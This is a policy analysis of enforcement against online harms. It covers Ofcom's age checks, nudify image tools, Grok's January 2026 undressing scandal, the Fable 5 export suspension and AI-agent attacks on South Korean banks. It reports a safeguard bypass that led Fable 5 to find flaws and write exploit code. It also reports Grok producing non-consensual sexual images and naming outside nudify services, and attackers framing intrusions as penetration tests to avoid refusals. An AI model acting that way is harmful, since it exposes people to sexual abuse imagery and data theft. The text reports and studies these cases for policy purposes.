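
### Ofcom's fines and investigations

By July 2026, Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult sites. Nearly three quarters of the sites then introduced age checks or blocked British visitors. Ofcom had also fined seven providers, which together ran 24 sites, a total of about £4.4 million for failing to check ages. The largest fine was £1.35 million, against 8579 LLC in February 2026. Ofcom had fined AVS Group, which runs 18 sites, £1 million in December 2025.

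Some sites changed their behaviour around the time they were fined. In July 2026 Ofcom fined the provider of fapello.com £630,000, including £30,000 for not answering a request for information on time, and the site now blocks British visitors. In September Ofcom fined another provider £730,000, and its site introduced age checks. A site that blocks all British visitors protects British children, or at least those without a VPN, even if it never pays its fine.

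Each enforcement case takes months, but a visitor can find another site in seconds. A site that complies also loses much of its traffic and advertising revenue, some of which may go to competitors that Ofcom has not yet noticed. Ofcom tries to correct for this by prioritising sites that are gaining users because they have no checks, and by considering how much a provider earned from breaking the rules when it sets a fine.

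Pornhub introduced age checks in July 2025. On September 23, 2026, Ofcom also began investigating whether the site had met its duty to keep children from seeing pornography, according to CNA's *UK media regulator investigates Pornhub over age checks* (2026). The opening of an investigation does not establish that Pornhub broke the law.

Enforcement against pirate films depended on a few internet providers being able to block most of the familiar sites at once. Age checks on pornography depended on site operators wanting to keep their lawful visitors or avoid fines, and on users not being able to easily find a site without checks or use a VPN.

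## AI tools that make sexual images without consent

Since 2022, people have used open-weight image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. An image model produces a picture from a written description, a photo or both. Some people run one on their own computers. Others use a *nudify service*, a website or app that turns an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude or a pornographic video. The people in the photos are overwhelmingly women and girls. This harm has the longest record of any from downloadable AI models, and governments and campaigners have targeted most of the enforcement points they used against online pharmacies and pirate sites.

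### From open image models to nudify services

The two best-known families of open-weight image models are Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and Flux, released in August 2024. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), developers train such models on huge collections of pictures from the web, including pornography, so the models learn what naked bodies look like. Developers can add safeguards to a new version, but people keep using earlier releases and copies that users have trained further on pornography, according to a lawsuit quoted by KQED, a Californian broadcaster. The capability lag gives little protection here, because a convincing fake doesn't require the latest model.

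A nudify service could filter requests, but its business is to fulfil them. Other people use photos of one person to make a small add-on file that lets an ordinary image model reproduce that person's face and body. Anyone who downloads the file can make pictures of that person at home without any company seeing the images.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted how many such files were publicly available. They collected all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "celebrity" up to December 2024 on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people tagged as celebrities were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

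Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of these depicted women. Civitai hosted about 1,900 of them and Hugging Face about 200.

The download figure measures availability better than harm. The researchers made no images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't test what the models produced, and some users may only want non-sexual images, such as an actor in a spacesuit. Only 14.5% of the "celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and very few had more explicit tags. But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave those tags off. A model downloaded once can also produce any number of images.

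### Visitors and revenue

In July 2025 Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudify websites for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. They estimated that the sites took in up to $36 million a year, which they believed was the first estimate of the trade's revenue.

In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites that could be used to make sexual images of people without their consent. Together they had 40.1 million unique visitors a month, but that total counts someone who visits five sites as five visitors. It also includes visitors to general photo editors and face-swapping tools that lacked safeguards, so some visitors had other purposes. Of the 181 sites, 163 were open to British users, and only two of those checked ages.

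Other counts cover different sites and periods. The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn* gives traffic for 16 sites in early 2024. Indicator followed ten leading sites in 2025, and Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) gives figures for the ten most visited sites a year later.

| Period | Sites counted | Traffic per month | Source |
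|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 16 sites that San Francisco sued | about 33 million visits | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | ten leading sites | just over 10 million visits | Indicator |
| December 2025–February 2026 | ten leading sites | about 54 million visits | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| October 2026 | ten most visited sites | over 38 million visits | Mantzarlis |

These lists differ too much to give a growth rate. The best comparison over time is of visits to Indicator's ten sites, which rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025. During those months, Civitai lost its card payments, San Francisco won its first settlement and Meta promised to stop nudify advertisements. One of the best-known services had nearly 2 million visits that October, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, but it may have taken customers from sites that closed. None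 of these figures suggests that the trade shrank.

### Card payments and Civitai

In the spring of 2025, Civitai tried to keep its card processor by banning some kinds of pornography and making content that showed real people harder to find. The processor still left, a day before the deadline by which Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) had told users to buy credits. By the end of May, Civitai had announced a ban on all models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai said that other payment companies would not continue talks without the ban, and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

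So card processors achieved within weeks what Civitai's own rules had not in more than two years. Tensor.Art, a smaller competitor, also came under pressure and restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that people who made such models were running out of easy places to post them.

But Civitai couldn't recall the copies. After it announced the ban, users organized an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Much more than a seventh of users may still have been able to find what they wanted, because people saving files in a hurry probably start with the popular ones. Hugging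 Face already prohibited content depicting people without their consent, but Hawkins and colleagues had found almost 200 such models there, which suggested that the company mostly waited for complaints.

Nudify services are less exposed to this pressure than Civitai was. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the busier sites and found that card payments went through companies that convert them into cryptocurrency. Customers see a familiar card form, but the nudify service does not need the merchant account that illegal pharmacies found so hard to replace. At least four of the sites also accepted a currency from the messaging app Telegram, which users can buy through Apple or Google. Some services still find customers much as the pharmacies did. One offers advertisers up to 40% of the revenue they bring in, close to the 37% that GlavMed and SpamIt paid.

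### App stores

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps, and both have removed some after outsiders found them. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found such apps in both stores with common search terms, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. California law penalizes anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps make sexual images of people without their consent. In July San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies letters about 13 apps, according to Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that Apple responded by removing three of the apps.

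For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google. They searched each company's app store for 14 terms, downloaded the first 15 apps from each search, and tested them with computer-generated photos of fictional women. Both stores blocked the most explicit search terms, but the researchers still found 135 apps that could undress a person in a photo or put them in a sexual video. Many of the apps had age ratings that allowed minors to download them, because the stores rely on developers to describe their own products.

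Three days after the researchers asked Apple for comment, the company announced stricter rules, including on apps that hide features from its reviewers. This suggests that an app store can act quickly when it has a reason to. However, apps removed from a store still worked on phones that already had them.

The 135 apps together had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, but these totals cover all uses of the apps, most of which were probably harmless. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, describes the $3.9 billion as money Apple and Google made, whereas the Tech Transparency Project describes it as the apps' revenue. Sherman, who runs campaigns for a women's rights group, also cites a *Wired* investigation that found more than 400 apps with such features. The lasting problem for the stores is that developers can present the same tool as a photo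 editor, much as peptide sellers call their products research chemicals.

### Advertising, hosting and sign-in

In June 2025, Meta promised to crack down on advertisements for nudify services and sued a company behind one such service. Indicator still counted at least 4,431 of these advertisements on Meta's platforms in the weeks after December 4, and more than 25,000 in 2025 as a whole.

Advertisers learned to avoid Meta's checks. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research company Graphika, describes advertisements that replaced words such as "undress" with hints and blurred pictures. Some linked to websites that showed a harmless page to automated checkers and the real service to people. The networks of Facebook pages behind the advertisements often used invented names and stock photos, so Meta could remove a page without affecting the business it advertised.

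A complete ban on advertising would probably leave the largest services with most of their visitors. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figures for ten leading sites, 52.5% of visits came from people going directly to the site and 25% from unpaid search results. Links on other websites brought 16%, social media 3.6% and display advertisements 2.7%. The advertisements that Indicator found mostly promoted smaller services, so a ban would do more to keep new services from growing than to shrink the largest ones.

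Nudify sites also use ordinary internet companies. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered content for 62 of their 85 sites, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Among the 181 sites in the 2026 survey, Cloudflare served 104 and Vercel served 28.

That concentration should make hosting a good point for enforcement, since two companies could disrupt nearly three quarters of the sites at once. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue warns that operators can quickly move to other companies, so the large ones would have to act together and sustain the effort. The institute found no sign that the companies knew how these customers used their services. Nobody has yet tried a coordinated withdrawal of services on this scale, and in December 2026 Mantzarlis found leading sites still relying on Cloudflare and Google.

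A site that lost Google sign-in would stay online, but its customers would have to create a new account with a service they may not trust. The film-blocking studies suggest that this kind of extra effort discourages some people.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, 2024). The suit relied on laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and unfair competition. His office did not yet know who owned many of the sites, and Fortune (2024) described them as based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

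In June 2025 one company settled for $100,000 and accepted a permanent court order, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). San Francisco City Attorney Chiu announced that ten of the most visited sites were already offline or closed to Californians, and later put the number at 11 in an interview with Indicator. The city had served papers on eight defendants and settled with two. It expected to win against at least three others because they had not responded.

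That is a good result for one city's lawyers working against anonymous foreign companies. But some of the sites blocked only visitors from California, which doesn't protect a Californian whose photo someone uploads in Texas. A company that ignores the court will probably ignore the penalty too. The lawsuit may have done more by persuading other firms to help, since the *Daily Journal* reports that internet companies assisted the city.

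### Laws on images and laws on tools

Most early laws dealt with the people who share sexual deepfakes and the platforms that carry them. Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, a platform must remove an image after someone reports it, and prosecutors may charge the person who posted it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored* that American and British rules now both require removal within 48 hours.

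These laws can limit how far an image spreads, but the tool that made it remains available. A Spanish court sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation for making nude images of classmates, and Fortune found that the service they had used was still online.

In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched websites associated with deepfake pornography for the 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the EU. The search linked 138 women, one in fourteen, and nine men to such material. Women in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes were no less likely to be linked to it. Shultz blames weak enforcement rather than the laws themselves. Another reason may be that a national law can do little when the image's creator, the tool and the website are all abroad. Some of the laws are also so new that the images may predate them.

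Britain has since made it a crime to create such an image as well as to share it, and has announced laws against nudify services themselves. Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from selling or operating systems in the EU that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a general image tool stays lawful if it has adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

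On the first day, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most visited nudify sites in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main step to comply with the law seemed to be a box that users tick to confirm that the person in the photo has consented. When the reporters uploaded a computer-generated photo of a woman, no site rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the woman did not exist. But a site that relies on a tick-box probably can't tell whether a real person has consented.

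One day is too short to judge the ban. The Commission seems to expect little cooperation from the sites, since it immediately asked the Apple and Google app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight models, so closing a service does not stop people from using such models to start another. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend its rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

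### Grok in January 2026

The largest public scandal over sexual deepfakes involved a closed model. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late 2025, users began replying to women's photos by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in degrading poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and the end of March 2026. Most were posted in the two weeks up to January 11.

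After a public outcry, the company limited image editing to paying users on January 9 and added safeguards against undressing people on January 14. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. Some images from December were still online in late March.

The episode is a reason to doubt that harm comes mainly from outside providers. xAI had a known owner, offices, paying customers and full control of its model, yet in early January its safeguards blocked very little of this abuse. In the displacement formula, *b* (the share of harm that safeguards block) was close to zero for these requests, so it hardly mattered how many people would have moved elsewhere. Once xAI decided to act, it could change the service for every user within days, which is possible only with a closed model.

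It is less clear how much harm the new safeguards prevented. Requests may have fallen partly because the news coverage faded, and some users may have gone to nudify services. Patane found users asking Grok which app had made a picture or which was best at making them, and Grok replied with the names of outside services and links to them. One user responded to a British government post about the planned ban by asking Grok which websites it might affect.

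For someone who moved, *r* (relative harm after the move) depends partly on what happens to the image. A fake nude that stays on one man's computer probably does less damage than one posted under the woman's photo for her followers to see. If the man posts it anyway, the harm is much the same whichever tool made it. Many of the requests on X seem to have been meant to humiliate a woman in public, and the safeguards removed the easiest way to do that. They may therefore have reduced harm even if nudify services gained visitors.

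Enforcement depended on the provider being, or relying on, a company with a reputation or legal presence to protect, and on outsiders continuing to report violations. It had little effect on people who already had a suitable model on their own computers.

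## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Grok stayed online while xAI added safeguards, but five months later a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its best closed model from all customers. Anthropic had launched two versions of the model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations doing defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic shut both down worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return until July.

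The order required Anthropic to withdraw a model, not to add safeguards. Customers' reactions are therefore better evidence of what happens when a leading model becomes unavailable than of what happens when it starts refusing more requests.

### From the letter to the shutdown

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who required a licence before any foreign national could use the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

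The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the Americans the order didn't cover. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

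On June 26 a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the model's return to July 1. Another account gives July 3, possibly because cloud companies restored access later.

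### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require one company to get a licence for a particular kind of export without announcing a general rule. The letter relied on a power to set temporary controls on emerging technology and on a regulation about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

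In the 1990s, the government counted posting an encryption program online as an export because foreigners could download it. Fable 5's users, however, never received a copy of the model. They sent text to a server and got text back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to fit into the export rules. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released", and the department wrote in 2016 that potential access isn't a release.

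The government's best reply is probably that access to Fable 5 allows *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Someone who can query Fable 5 often enough can copy part of its ability. But the same essay points out that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, even though a skilled programmer can reconstruct source code from it.

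Earlier official advice also favoured Anthropic's customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside its export powers. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. One customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department lifted the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had the power.

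In July the head of the export control bureau told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The bypass that Amazon found

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. The letter gave no technical details. According to CyberScoop, a report from Amazon had alarmed the administration. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

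Anthropic replied on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. On June 30, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, had all found the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, the cheapest one it sells.

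Anthropic wanted its product back, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 gave no protection against anyone who wanted to find these particular flaws, because Kimi K2.7 was a full substitute (*r* was 1) and could not be withdrawn by letter. Four members of Congress raised the same issue in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), released by Representative Liccardo's office. They asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the ability that worried the department, and whether the department had tested them.

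The government may have worried about what the bypass could lead to. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and in June no open-weight model came close to its hacking skill. A general bypass that unlocked all of that skill would have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere, so *r* would have been near zero and a shutdown would have prevented harm. Anthropic says outside testers, including the British and American governments, had found no general bypass. Nobody has published evidence that Amazon's technique was one.

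The suspension did end with a new safeguard, a filter Anthropic trained that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also stops more harmless programming requests than were stopped before the suspension, which makes the product slightly more restrictive for lawful customers.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Customers can change models without opening a new account, so OpenRouter's traffic should quickly show which models they switch to when another becomes unavailable. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each company's share of the tokens in OpenRouter customers' prompts.

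| Week in June 2026 | All companies, tokens | Anthropic | GLM | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 launched and suspended) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter) | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points in two weeks, and *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that most of the loss went to Z.ai's GLM models.

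The timing makes this hard to establish. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. It was the strongest open-weight model yet and cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, so it would have attracted customers even if Fable 5 had stayed available.

GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter on June 16. For the three days before that, Fable 5 was already gone, and customers there who wanted to switch to GLM had to use the older GLM-5.1. Traffic to GLM-5.1 fell during those days, from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion, and the jump came on the day GLM-5.2 arrived. This suggests that the suspension by itself didn't send people to GLM. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two of the three days were a weekend and GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable 5.

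The amounts don't match well either. Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth, a loss of 0.32 trillion. GLM's 6.7% share in the fourth week was about 2.1 trillion. Even if every token that Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, that would explain only 15% of GLM's traffic. A fairer comparison assumes that Anthropic would have kept its 20.7% share of a growing market:

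20.7% × 32 trillion = 6.6 trillion, or 1.0 trillion more than it had

That would still explain less than half of GLM's traffic. The assumption is also generous, because the second week included the rush to try a new model. Compared with the first week, before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic's share was only 1.5 points lower and its traffic was about a trillion tokens higher.

GLM's share in early June was not really zero. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM-5.1 alone handled

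63 billion × 7 ÷ 24 trillion ≈ 1.8% of the first week's traffic

The later shares roughly match the daily figures for GLM-5.2 alone, so *Quantitative Analysis* probably left out GLM-5.1. With both models counted, GLM's share rose from about 1.3% in the second week to about 7.2% in the fourth, a gain of about 6 points instead of 6.7. The correction is small, but the published shares are clearly less exact than they look.

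One platform is also a poor guide to the whole market. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) states that its data exclude everyone who buys directly from a model's developer, and that tokens measure neither users nor spending. People who choose a service built for switching are presumably more willing to switch than most. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the platform's four most-used models already all came from Chinese companies in the week before the order's effects could show.

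### Leaving or adding a second supplier

The order may have pushed customers towards models that no government can withdraw. Z.ai encouraged them by announcing that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", and its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order. Foreign customers had the most reason to heed this argument, because the order was aimed at them. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared that Washington might cut them off, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026).

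Switching to another American company didn't remove that fear. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The other reading is that most customers stayed with Anthropic, and that some added a second supplier in case of another suspension. A technology analyst quoted by Chen and Soni of Reuters expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending some jobs to a Chinese model and the rest to the models they already used. Okta (2026), which manages employees' logins, found that the share of companies using a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points in June. That is consistent with companies looking for backup suppliers, though they were already moving towards using more than one provider.

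Spending data support the second reading, at least for American businesses. Ramp, a corporate card provider, analyzes its business customers' payments in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). The share of customers paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, although Fable 5 was unavailable for more than half the month. Only 5.8% of customers that spent money on AI used platforms offering many models, including open-weight ones, and 93.2% of those customers also paid Anthropic. By August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's share had reached 43.8%, and the share of AI spenders using such platforms had grown only to 6.4%.

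Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Fable 5 sold slowly after its return, accounting for about 11% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models, but analysts and investors blamed its price more than the risk of another suspension.

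Open-weight models grew both before and after the order on a second routing service, run by the software company Vercel. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) puts their share of tokens on the service at 11% in April and 29% in June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts it at 36% in July. A suspension of less than three weeks can't explain a trend that had begun two months earlier. Anthropic's share of spending on the service fell from 65% in May to 61% in June and returned to 65% in July.

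Vercel also found that Fable 5's daily traffic returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. The model had been available for only four days in June, so most teams that wanted it had not had time to try it. The original teams might also have left for good, but Vercel doesn't report how many came back.

Z.ai's GLM models remained widely used on OpenRouter. In the week of November 2, Z.ai had 7.4% of requests and Anthropic had 5.8%, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for that month. The June shares counted tokens, not requests, so we can't tell from these figures whether either company gained or lost share. Both companies were also selling newer models by November.

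The evidence therefore suggests that the order sped up a move towards open-weight models among some developers but drove few American businesses away from Anthropic. There is much less evidence about customers abroad, whom Ramp's data don't cover. The evidence also can't provide a value for *m*, the share of blocked harm that moves, because almost all of this traffic is ordinary work and the totals wouldn't reveal an attacker who switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2.

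If Anthropic had published the model's weights, the letter could not have stopped people from using existing copies. The order was enforceable because Anthropic alone controlled access to the model and had too much at stake in the United States to defy it.

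## The attacks on South Korean banks in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, a single attacker broke into a series of South Korean financial firms and left files about their own AI sessions on publicly accessible servers. The attacker had used two Chinese open-weight models and a closed American one. These files provide more evidence about which models criminals choose than the June traffic figures do.

### Sixteen firms in two weeks

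The breaches came to light on September 30, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). A week later, officials knew that seven firms and about 68,000 people were affected. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that the Financial Services Commission, the industry's regulator, had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records by October 14. The firms included four banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin, BNK Busan and Hana), four savings banks and two cryptocurrency businesses. The attackers got names, contact details and resident registration numbers, but the commission had found no evidence that they got account or card numbers.

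Shinhan and Yegaram Savings Bank suffered most of the damage. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 25,000 for Shinhan and 40,000 for Yegaram, while Kookmin reported 119 customers and Hana 89. The total is small for South Korea, where a breach at the retailer Coupang had affected 33 million users the year before. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor quoted in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), thinks the damage was limited because the attackers entered through supporting networks, which have weaker security than the banks' core systems. One bank lost data through a service that loan brokers used to check on applications.

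The commission also reviewed security at 555 financial firms and found failings at 130 of them, or 23.4%. Common problems included missing security updates, poor oversight of systems that their makers no longer supported, and nobody watching for intrusions at night. The review covered far more firms than the attackers hit, so it can't explain each breach. But if such basic gaps are this common, an attacker probably doesn't need the most capable model to find a way in.

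### The search for the attacker

The police assigned 28 investigators. By October 8 they had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of which the attacker had used to avoid being traced, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

The best clues about the attacker came from the American security firm CrowdStrike, which published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on October 7. The report concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session, the attacker asked for help finding groups that trade in stolen Korean data. In another, they asked for a security researcher's résumé and gave their age as 26 and their home as Maoming, a city in southern China, though they had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would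 make them 19. A man reached at a phone number from the report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

One person may not have been responsible for all 16 breaches. CrowdStrike published its findings a week before the regulator's count reached 16, and on October 14 the regulator was still investigating whether a single group had carried out the attacks. In November an FBI alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), described the Korean campaign and gave a figure of about 67,000 people, close to the early count.

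### One attacker, three models

ARTEX is a program for *penetration testing*, in which security staff try to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 published it for free in July 2026. It contains no AI model, so users connect it to one of their choice, such as Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. ARTEX then directs the model through the test with little human help.

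The attacker's copy of ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also ran Anthropic's coding program Claude Code with GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in CAISI's tests, and with Grok 4.6, a closed model from xAI.

Many headlines therefore named Claude as one of the attacker's tools, which may be misleading. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, and the user can connect it to another company's model. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that some of the sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and that it is unclear which model ran the others, so an Anthropic model may or may not have been involved.

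The choice of DeepSeek for the main job fits a wider pattern. The FBI reports that Chinese models are the most common on attackers' copies of ARTEX, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. It attributes this to their ability, fairly low cost, and lack of visible safeguards against requests that look like penetration testing. CAISI had found the same weakness in GLM-5.2, so an attacker who presents the work as a security test may not need to remove any refusals.

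The attacks are evidence about *r* (relative harm after the move), at least for targets like these. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model for most of the work and got the data, so *r* was probably close to 1 and the capability lag gave the banks little protection. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters that AI had let one person attack many targets in a very short time. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security in Seoul, estimated that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale.

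The case provides much less evidence about *m*, the share of blocked harm that moves. It would count as displacement only if the attacker chose DeepSeek because a closed model's safeguards had stopped them, and CrowdStrike's findings don't establish that. The attacker may just have preferred a cheap model in their own language. They also had Grok, so if DeepSeek had refused to help, they could have tried moving the other way, from an open-weight model to a closed one.

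### Access through a reseller

If the attacker had run DeepSeek on their own machines, no company could have cut them off. But CrowdStrike thinks they "likely accessed DeepSeek via" a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny. A reseller charges customers to pass their requests to a company that runs the model. So the main model probably ran on such a company's computers, though it is unknown whether that company was DeepSeek or another one using the published weights. It is also unknown how the attacker reached GLM-5.3.

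The campaign therefore probably had an enforcement point, but a poor one. A host that sells through a reseller sees many people's requests under one large account. It can filter each request, but banning the account also cuts off the reseller's lawful customers. The reseller can ban one customer, but it earns money from that customer and may have little reason to ask what the requests are for. Nudify services hide behind payment companies in much the same way.

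An attacker who loses a reseller can also find another, or rent machines and run the weights without a host. This attacker could have avoided hosts, but that would have taken more work and money. CrowdStrike's evidence suggests that the attacker found it easier to pay one.

### ARTEX after its withdrawal

ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, tried to stop the misuse. On October 8, a day after CrowdStrike's report, the developer announced that there would be no more public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The program's GitHub page then disappeared.

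It made little difference to attackers. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX installations visible on the internet, and the FBI expects the true number to be much higher. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) describes modified versions in 11 families, an English translation and a paid edition. One copy, which had been downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that gave strangers control of the computer running it.

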